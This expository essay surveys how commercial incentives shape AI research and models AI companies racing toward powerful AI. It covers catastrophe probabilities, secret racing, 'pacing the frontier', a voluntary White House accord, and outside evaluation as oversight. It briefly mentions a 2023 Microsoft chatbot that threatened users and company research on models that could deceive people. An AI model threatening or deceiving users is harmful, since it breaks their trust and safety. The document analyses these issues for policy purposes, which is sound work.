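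This fits a commercial explanation fairly well. Paying customers notice when a model invents facts, while misinformation mostly harms other people. But the counts are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use different words, as well as research that a company doesn't publish. Strauss and colleagues also mention a second cause. Many people who founded or joined AI companies already cared most about catastrophic risks from the models, so they might have chosen the same topics at a charity.

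### Compute, data and people

Companies can also affect research that they neither direct nor pay for, because they own things that researchers need. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson gave an early warning about this in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). Houssard cites their finding that companies had built all ten of the largest AI models. Academics who can't train such a model have to choose a question they can study with a smaller one, or ask a company for access. This affects the research agenda even if nobody wants academics to study one thing rather than another, because some experiments are impossible without such a model.

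Developers have data on how millions of people use their models and where the models fail, while outsiders mostly have old or partial collections of conversations. This may be one reason even universities publish so little on what happens after models are released.

A social media company can have great power over research about itself when it is the only source of the data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how platforms gave academics generous access to data in the mid-2010s and later restricted it. X told some researchers to delete the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. Meta worked with outside academics to study the 2020 US election, but they needed its approval for every experimental design. The observer who oversaw the project called the arrangement "independence by permission".

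Hiring also steers research, though less obviously. About 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight to industry, and Houssard compares this with about 40% at a French synthetic biology laboratory that sociologists had already called highly industrialised. Academia loses teachers and referees as well as researchers, and the mix of people who remain changes. In the terms of the Aghion model, company salaries attract scientists who don't much mind being directed, while those who most value independence stay in academia. The two groups would then study different topics even if no manager ever vetoed a project, so a difference in topics can't by itself show that companies suppress research.

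### Funding outsiders and the tobacco comparison

Companies also pay for research at universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The study uses "Big Tech" loosely, counting any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, a list of more than 3,000 names.

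Among papers from 2018 to 2022, the citation figures were:

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The medians, which show a twofold gap between company funding and other funding, are a safer guide than the study's headline percentages. Those show a larger gap, with high citation impact for 12% of company-funded papers, 4% of those with other funding and 2% of unfunded ones. But they come from dividing a citation index by the number of papers, and the index grows more slowly than the number of papers, which gives the smallest group an advantage.

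The study offers much weaker evidence for its other claim, that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than papers in general cited them. This gap was even larger for publicly funded papers and for unfunded papers. Company-funded papers also cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months.

None of this shows that money changed anyone's conclusions. Companies may fund researchers who are already successful, and some of their papers introduce widely used tools, such as Meta's programming library PyTorch. The correlation between type of funding and citations is also weak, at 0.133. Squaring it shows that funding explains less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and Ruas report.

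Critics of technology companies worry about bias in research on the harms of the companies' products, and they often compare the companies to the tobacco industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeats a thought experiment by Abdalla and Abdalla, who ask readers to imagine a health policy conference funded by tobacco companies, with many speakers on their payroll. Technology companies sponsor most AI conferences, and a large majority of the computer science academics Abdalla and Abdalla examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one.

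The tobacco industry rarely needed scientists to lie, because honest research can still add up to a misleading body of evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe two ways companies bring this about. In "industrial selection", a company funds researchers whose existing beliefs and methods tend to produce results that suit it. Those researchers then publish more, win promotion and become editors, while others struggle. In "industrial distraction", a company pays for sound research on other causes of the harm linked to its product. Tobacco firms promoted work on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola funded research on exercise and obesity.

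Some of this may have happened in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of them from only 20%. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Company ties were more common than average in papers on how users share misinformation and less common in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

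Industrial distraction would produce that pattern, which draws attention to users and away from the product. However, the study can't show whether ties to a company changed researchers' interests or whether companies chose people who already had those interests. Its definition of a tie is also broad, and includes a single paper written with a Microsoft employee even if the later study concerns Facebook.

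The tobacco comparison is closest for studies of whether an AI product harms people, because a company can gain from doubt about the harm. Most AI papers are instead about making systems work, and a company that funds computer vision research wants correct results because it hopes to use them. The danger there is a narrow choice of topics rather than false reassurance. Even so, several AI companies publish research on how their own models could deceive or endanger people, whereas tobacco companies hid such findings about their products for decades.

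### Control over what gets published

Company researchers usually need permission to publish, and they have less to lose if they don't publish. In Houssard's sample, 23% of purely academic papers were formally published after first appearing online, compared with 14% of mixed papers and 5% of purely industrial ones. Company teams also aimed at fewer, prestigious journals. These differences in publishing habits are weak evidence of whether anyone withheld an unwelcome result.

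A company may withhold findings to keep ideas from rivals. According to Strauss and colleagues, Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, reportedly for this reason. A company may also want to avoid embarrassment. Microsoft released a chatbot in 2023 that sometimes threatened its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its causes. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft would have borne all the bad publicity.

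The most direct evidence of interference comes from documents and witnesses rather than citation counts. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal papers and said the company had deleted evidence of risks to children who used its virtual reality products. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data. Meta responded that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. If the employees' account is right, it shows influence rather than just correlation, because it identifies who intervened and what researchers did differently as a result. But it covers only one company's social products and doesn't show how often AI developers do the same.

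Researchers can also tilt a result through their choice of statistical threshold. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta's own researchers used a lenient threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The election studies with outside academics used a much stricter one. Those studies found an apparent 2.6% drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, which would have met the lenient threshold but failed the strict one. The election team followed good practice in using a strict threshold to test many outcomes, but anyone who compares the published benefits with the published harms will get a skewed picture.

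### What companies contribute, and how universities go wrong

Companies also do much of the best-known work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Their lead in citations is probably bigger, because the data left out the 13,000 citations of one of OpenAI's most influential alignment papers. Safety research also made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'.

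Citations also exaggerate the companies' lead. Company papers attract far more attention than academic papers on the same subject, perhaps because readers want to know how famous products work. Google DeepMind was the only company ahead of the universities in number of safety papers. Still, profit doesn't seem to have driven companies out of alignment research, since they have the models to study and a model that does what its user wants is easier to sell.

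Academic freedom doesn't guarantee useful research. In the Aghion model, scientists who follow their own interests may spend their time on puzzles of no value to anyone else. Academics also face pressure to publish often. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities judge staff by counting papers and citations, that rankings push whole institutions toward quantity, and that AI now makes such targets easy to meet. Houssard finds that purely academic teams publish faster and in less prestigious venues, and that more of their papers appear in predatory journals, which charge authors and do very little checking.

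Chesterman and Loy also see early signs that AI-assisted writing is flooding peer review and the websites where researchers post papers before review. Some publishers have responded by limiting daily submissions. Company researchers and hobbyists write papers too, so the flood doesn't prove that university incentives are to blame. But one would expect a flood if institutions reward the number of papers and software makes each one easier to write.

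Academics share some of the priorities that critics blame on companies. Casper and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that authors justified their work mainly by technical performance and seldom by users' rights or ethical principles. Universities still played a major role in the field for much of that period. Moving research back to universities might widen the range of topics without making societal benefit the main goal.

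Public funders steer research too. Klinger and colleagues cite nuclear power, where early military demand led the industry to settle on a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use. Chesterman and Loy point to recent American experience as evidence that a government can use research grants to enforce political loyalty. An academic with one public funder may be no freer than a company researcher with one employer. Several independent funders would help in both cases.

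### Why commercial pressure is hard to identify

Even when a team inside a company openly changes direction, it can be hard to tell why. Suppose an AI company's interpretability team, which studies how the calculations inside a model produce its behaviour, gives up trying to fully explain neural networks and works instead on safety tools that could be ready much sooner.

To an outsider, this would look like what the Aghion model predicts for a firm, because the team has dropped an open-ended scientific goal for work that should pay off sooner. Investors' time horizons and competition with other companies could both have contributed.

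But there are at least two other good explanations. One approach may have stalled while another was working, and a university group with secure funding might have made the same choice. Also, researchers who expect much more powerful models within a year or two have reason to prefer a partial safeguard that is ready in time over a full explanation that isn't, whoever pays them.

Evidence from inside the company could help separate these explanations, for example by showing whether the researchers or their managers first proposed the change, and whether the team's budget depended on it. A comparison with interpretability groups at universities and non-profits would also help. If those groups turned to short-term work at about the same time, the scientific explanation or the one based on urgency would become more likely. If they continued with the older goal and made good progress, commercial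 pressure would become more plausible.

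## How competition between companies affects speed and safety

Rivals, as well as funders, put pressure on a company's research. A company that spends an extra six months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor in the meantime. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes this as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them be careful, yet each can gain by being slightly less careful than the rest. The three researchers, who then worked at OpenAI, thought the problem would be worst where being first is most valuable, but noted that being first is sometimes worth little because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

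Most of the evidence on how competition between AI companies affects speed and safety comes from mathematical models and small experiments, because nobody can rerun the industry with a different number of companies.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

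A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all of them choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε then faces this trade-off:

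- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the gain is ε × se/µ.
- If it would have won anyway, it is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs ε/n.

Teams cut safety until further cuts would hurt them as much as help them, which happens at s = µ/(en). If that figure is above 1, they choose full safety. Safety can fall as the number of teams, n, grows, because a team with many competitors seldom wins and so seldom suffers from its own carelessness. The advantage it gains from reducing safety stays the same.

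With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose full safety, but five teams choose s = 0.4 and cause a disaster 60% of the time. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the five teams' risk to 20%. The formulas for better-informed teams give these probabilities of disaster, again with µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
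| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that can see a rival close behind also takes more risk. Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If capability matters much more than risk-taking (µ = 10) and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers that risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others.

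The model's main weakness is that each team chooses once and then the race ends. Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead. A company in such a race can see what its rivals do and respond, which creates possibilities that Armstrong and colleagues left out.

### How much faster do competitors go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares how fast competing companies would develop AI with and without a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every frontier developer at once. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

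Each company gives a fixed share of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research, and the rest to customers. Cutting the capability share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period only from 18 months to about 22, because the company's compute doubles every six months regardless.

The hazard at any time is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. It rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. If companies slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the hazard at that level. Gan calls the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay "the value of a month", V.

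A company that is deciding whether to accept that month has three reasons to refuse:

- **Impatience.** It would rather have its profits sooner, which Gan sets at r = 0.25% a month.
- **Shared hazard.** A catastrophe at any company wipes out all of them. When one of three companies slows down alone, it pays the whole cost of its own delay, but two thirds of the safety benefit goes to its rivals.
- **The contest.** Some of the industry's final value is a prize for commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a company's odds. With Gan's numbers, a company one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

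Under a common rule, only impatience remains. All companies arrive together, so one of them wins the prize whatever the pace, and the rule takes account of the hazard to everyone. The conditions for accepting a month of delay are:

- Under a common rule: V ≥ r
- For a racing company: V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company requires 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the requirement under the common rule.

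| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

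The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and then chose κ so that the model would produce that share. The model estimates how much more slowly the same companies would choose to go if they decided together, provided the assumptions are right. It is not evidence that competition creates a 75% risk of catastrophe.

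The common rule is also close to a halt. Capability research would start with only 0.06% of compute, and it would finish in 69 months only because compute kept doubling every six months. By then, 0.06% of compute would be more than three times what 50% was at the start. A common rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would reduce the risk much less, leaving it at 47%.

The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making good use of the extra time. In the baseline, a year of safety research removes about 64% of the hazard at every later level of capability. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, a slower pace would only add months of exposure, and even companies bound by a common rule would choose to go fast. People who think researchers need more capable models before they can learn much about safety should therefore expect a smaller benefit from delay than Gan does.

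### Is the prize or the shared danger to blame?

The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which change Gan makes first. If Gan first removes the contest, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the common rule's 5.8%. If Gan first makes each company count all the harm from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders.

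The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that ignores most of the harm it causes will take a larger risk for the same prize.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan assumes a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average. If the probability is below about 11.8%, impatience and shared hazard are enough to make companies race at least as hard as Gan assumes they do, even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers have found median probabilities of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because Gan's probability applies only to a world where a full-speed takeoff happens, but many experts would probably choose a number well below 75%.

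The effect of adding companies is less certain than the table suggests. Gan's baseline assumes that three companies working at a given pace create the same total danger as five. If each new company adds danger of its own, companies may slow down as competitors are added. Total risk still rises with every added company in the cases Gan calculated, but those calculations don't prove that it always does.

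A company achieves fairly little by holding back alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

Gan also finds that, in theory, openness could replace a common rule. If every company published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and the race would end. Each company's research would also advance every company, so each would face the full danger it created, and together they would choose the same pace as under a common rule. This requires much more than releasing a model's weights. If companies publish late or keep some research private, they have a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could read the findings without publishing their own.

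### When companies might slow down by themselves

In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace and keeps it, so one cannot slow down in response to another slowing down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a constant speed g. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

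A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold, and that the hazard has the same value λ everywhere above it. If both race, their profits grow by α − β a year until disaster strikes. If both pace themselves, advancing only as fast as the threshold, profits grow by g(α − β) a year with no danger. If the firms discount future profits at rate r, each firm's future profits are worth the following number of years of current profit:

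- Both pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- Both racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, profits grow by 20% a year in a race and 10% a year with pacing, so both firms do better by pacing when the hazard is above 10% a year. At a discount rate of 30%, pacing is worth five years of current profit, while racing is worth 6.7 years if the hazard is 5% and four years if it is 15%.

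Even when both firms would prefer to pace, they may race. A situation is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, a higher threshold that doesn't depend on β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, that threshold is 25% a year. A firm tied with a rival that always races can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival's model then becomes the most capable, and the most capable model determines the hazard. A firm with a small lead can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up, and it loses its lead by doing so.

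In this example, when the hazard is below 10%, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Between 10% and 25%, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 25%, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth. More patient firms also find pacing easier to sustain if the hazard increases as capability moves further above the threshold. But pacing requires a firm that is ahead to wait for the other to catch up, which real companies might find hard to accept. If both firms are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that they prefer to keep racing, so an industry that postpones pacing for long enough may no longer want to do it.

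### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

AI companies usually have stronger private models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can react. The threat that the rival will return to all-out racing is meant to deter this, but that response comes too late to erase the lead.

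In the middle range of hazards, pacing can therefore survive only if the lag is short enough. Putting the example's numbers into their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 11% a year | 4 months |
| 12% a year | 8 months |
| 15% a year | 22 months |

The exact figures come from made-up inputs, but the pattern is still informative. Firms that only slightly prefer pacing need to find out about cheating within months, while firms facing a greater danger can tolerate more secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR, track companies' internal progress so that cheating would be discovered sooner.

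Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because the firms use the information differently. In the earlier model, teams can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only encourage them to cut corners. In the later one, firms can punish a rival for speeding up, and they need information to do it. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if companies already have some agreement to enforce. Without one, publishing a ranking of companies' private models might just make those in second and third place try harder.

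### What people do in a simulated race

All of these models assume that companies calculate well and pursue profit. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple online race. They recruited 471 people and included 338 in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company, and in every round chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

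The player who went furthest won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players would therefore have expected to earn much more if they both always chose Safe. Players in each of those groups still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

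People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices, although the researchers had predicted both before collecting the data. The opponent's last move mattered most. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the opponent had played Unsafe as after the opponent had played Safe. This fits the range in Fudenberg and Koh's model where each firm does whatever it expects the other to do.

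The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead more likely to choose it again.

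The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show that competition itself made people less careful. Its setbacks hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt competitors and everyone else. The findings about opponents and race position came from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. They added the 10% group later, and it had a different mix of nationalities, which could explain some of its higher rate of Unsafe play. Online participants playing for a few pounds may also not think the way chief executives do.

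In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Two models also played in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding players had no consistent effect. It also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition.

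The models may not have understood the game well. When tested on it, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Telling a model to act as a risk-taking executive instead of a cautious one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are useful to anyone planning to simulate companies with AI agents, but they provide very little evidence about how real companies compete.

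### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

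The leaders of competing companies could sincerely ask for a rule to slow the race while still ordering more chips, and the models help explain why. In Gan's model, all three companies would earn more in expectation under a common rule, but each would speed up if it could do so alone. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

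But an insincere chief executive could say the same things. Endorsing a limit doesn't constrain a company until someone enforces it. A better test would be whether companies accept inspections of their private models, and whether those in the lead agree to terms that let others catch up.

A main objection to pacing is that if one company or country slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of this argument to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. Gan's figures partly support it, because when one company holds back, its two rivals keep most of their speed. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against a rule that binds everyone.

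The effect of a common rule depends on which companies it covers. A rule for American companies would leave out Chinese developers, whose best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only a few months. Under Gan's common rule, American companies could sell the compute they saved to customers, so their income would not necessarily fall at first. But within months those customers could download an equally good model from a company outside the rule. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, governments would need to see each other's progress quickly, which is probably harder than sending an evaluator into a company.

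The other objection is that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits. The writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz have both made this argument, although Horowitz's firm invests in AI start-ups and so has its own interest in the outcome. Gan's model gives the objection some support, because its common rule is the pace that maximises the companies' joint profits, which is how economists describe a cartel. The rule leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to people who own no shares in these companies. The first omission makes the companies' preferred pace too slow for society and the second makes it too fast, and the model can't show which effect is larger. The companies' support for pacing is therefore poor evidence that their preferred version is right.

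Competition law reflects the same worry. Rivals that agreed to delay their products would normally draw regulators' attention. Gan suggests the law could treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but accepts that even a narrow exemption might do harm.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains, small losses if others cheat, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Frontier companies may well meet the last condition, but a company that cooperates while others cheat could lose a lot. Anthropic, for example, has fixed compute bills about as large as its yearly sales. If it slowed down and its rivals didn't, it could run into financial trouble long before anyone learned whether the extra caution was worthwhile.

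### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. The US president signed it together with the heads of the chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Gan describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
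- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI, though according to its text, governments might later write the four layers into law.

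Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. This follows almost directly from the model, in which only the prize, the shared hazard and impatience determine speed. If the accord worked as intended and every company raised safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety research, it would be 4.1%. The gap is partly because racing companies respond to safer conditions by going faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. In a separate calculation, where safety research becomes more productive instead, this response cancels 26% to 34% of the improvement.

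A fall from 75% to 53.6% would still be a very large benefit for a voluntary agreement, if audits could bring it about. But the accord sets no minimum for safety research, and Gan's model does not measure how well audits and board committees work.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is hard to sustain because companies take time to discover that a rival has pulled ahead. The accord could also help by shortening this lag, since outside evaluators will learn about unreleased models and regular meetings could give rivals a chance to find out whether anyone is ahead. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and it contains no agreement on pace that the information could help enforce. Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it either. For now it looks like an agreement one would expect from companies in a race, since each can sign it without falling behind.

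### Several developers or one

The models give some support to having fewer developers. In Gan's formula, a company with no rivals has the same reason to slow down as a group under a common rule, because it has no contest to win and no competitors to endanger. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge would be the most useful way to reduce their number.

Partial mergers reduce the risk less than a complete merger does. In Gan's baseline, going from three companies to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while going from five to four changes nothing because companies develop at maximum speed with either number. A common rule achieves as much as a complete merger while leaving several companies in place, so customers keep a choice and no single organisation holds all the power. However, the rule has to be enforced because companies could cheat, a problem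 that doesn't arise with a single developer. Neither option removes competition from abroad.

Public ownership doesn't end a race by itself. A public laboratory that tried to beat three companies at the frontier would be a fourth competitor, and in Gan's baseline another competitor makes everyone go faster. The laboratory's incentive to cut corners would grow with what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, meaning how much it minds a rival succeeding safely instead. A university consortium might mind very little, but a government that regards a foreign breakthrough as a disaster would mind a great deal, and might take more risks than a company would.

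None of these models includes the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner, such as earlier treatments for disease. Gan's common rule delays the end of the takeoff period by 51 months. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much researchers could learn about safety in that time, and the models take both as given.

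## Where profit and public benefit part, and what could realign them

Even a company with no rivals would have to choose between work that shows up in its results and work that doesn't. Economists' analysis of the same choice in ordinary jobs helps explain why an AI developer might neglect societal benefit without anyone deciding to.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way may work harder, but they may also stop encouraging what the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Factory workers paid per item have a similar reason to neglect quality and wear out the machines. Rewarding one task changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

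Suppose an employee is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they're divided between two tasks. The week's work is worth, in dollars, the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. The employer asks for an even split and gets 20 × 20 = $400. Then the employer offers a bonus for each hour on the first task only, because nobody can measure the second. The employee now works 45 hours, all on the first task, and produces 45 × 0 = $0.

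This example is extreme because the work is worthless unless the employee does both tasks. But Holmstrom and Milgrom show more generally that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed salary, even when one task can be measured well.

An employer can also restrict the competing activity. A clerk on a fixed salary should have less freedom to do private business at work than a salesperson on commission, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to focus on the job. Or the employer can split the work, giving the measurable tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to someone on a salary.

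Capability is the part of an AI company's work that can be measured. Benchmark scores and revenue figures are available quickly, and some of Anthropic's funding depends on its compute capacity or sales. No investor is known to have made funding conditional on a measure of societal benefit.

The theory fits AI companies imperfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer wants both tasks done, while most investors mainly want a profit. A perfect measure of societal benefit would therefore change little unless somebody also paid for that benefit. Profit and societal benefit also overlap much more than the tasks in the example, since a more capable model may be better at both designing drugs and writing software. The conflict is over benefits that don't follow from greater capability or revenue.

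### When buyers notice quality

Profit and public benefit align best when the buyer can judge the product. An accounting firm that buys an AI tool will find out if the tool makes up figures, and can stop paying for it. Revenue then measures part of the benefit, and the developer has a reason to make the tool reliable.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how far this reason applies when one company sells a model to several competing businesses. For example, several travel agencies might put the same model into their customer service chatbots. The model lowers each agency's costs but sometimes gives bad advice, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The provider and the agencies can each reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training. The provider's training helps every agency, though it suits each one less well than training on that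 agency's own data.

The provider moves first and chooses how much safety data to buy. It then bargains with each business over the access fee, the businesses buy any extra data they want, and finally they compete for customers. A business that uses N units of safety data has a cost per sale of a + b/N^β, where b is the cost of accidents that data can prevent and β is how quickly data prevents them. If data costs λ per unit, each business wants the following total amount:

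- N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

A is the profit a business loses when its cost per sale rises. The industry as a whole loses less, because some customers who leave one business go to its rivals. Competing businesses therefore buy more safety data than would maximise their joint profits. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five businesses with β = 1, assuming they all buy some data themselves. "Market welfare" is industry profit plus customers' gains from the products.

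| Similarity of products (0 to 1) | Safety data compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

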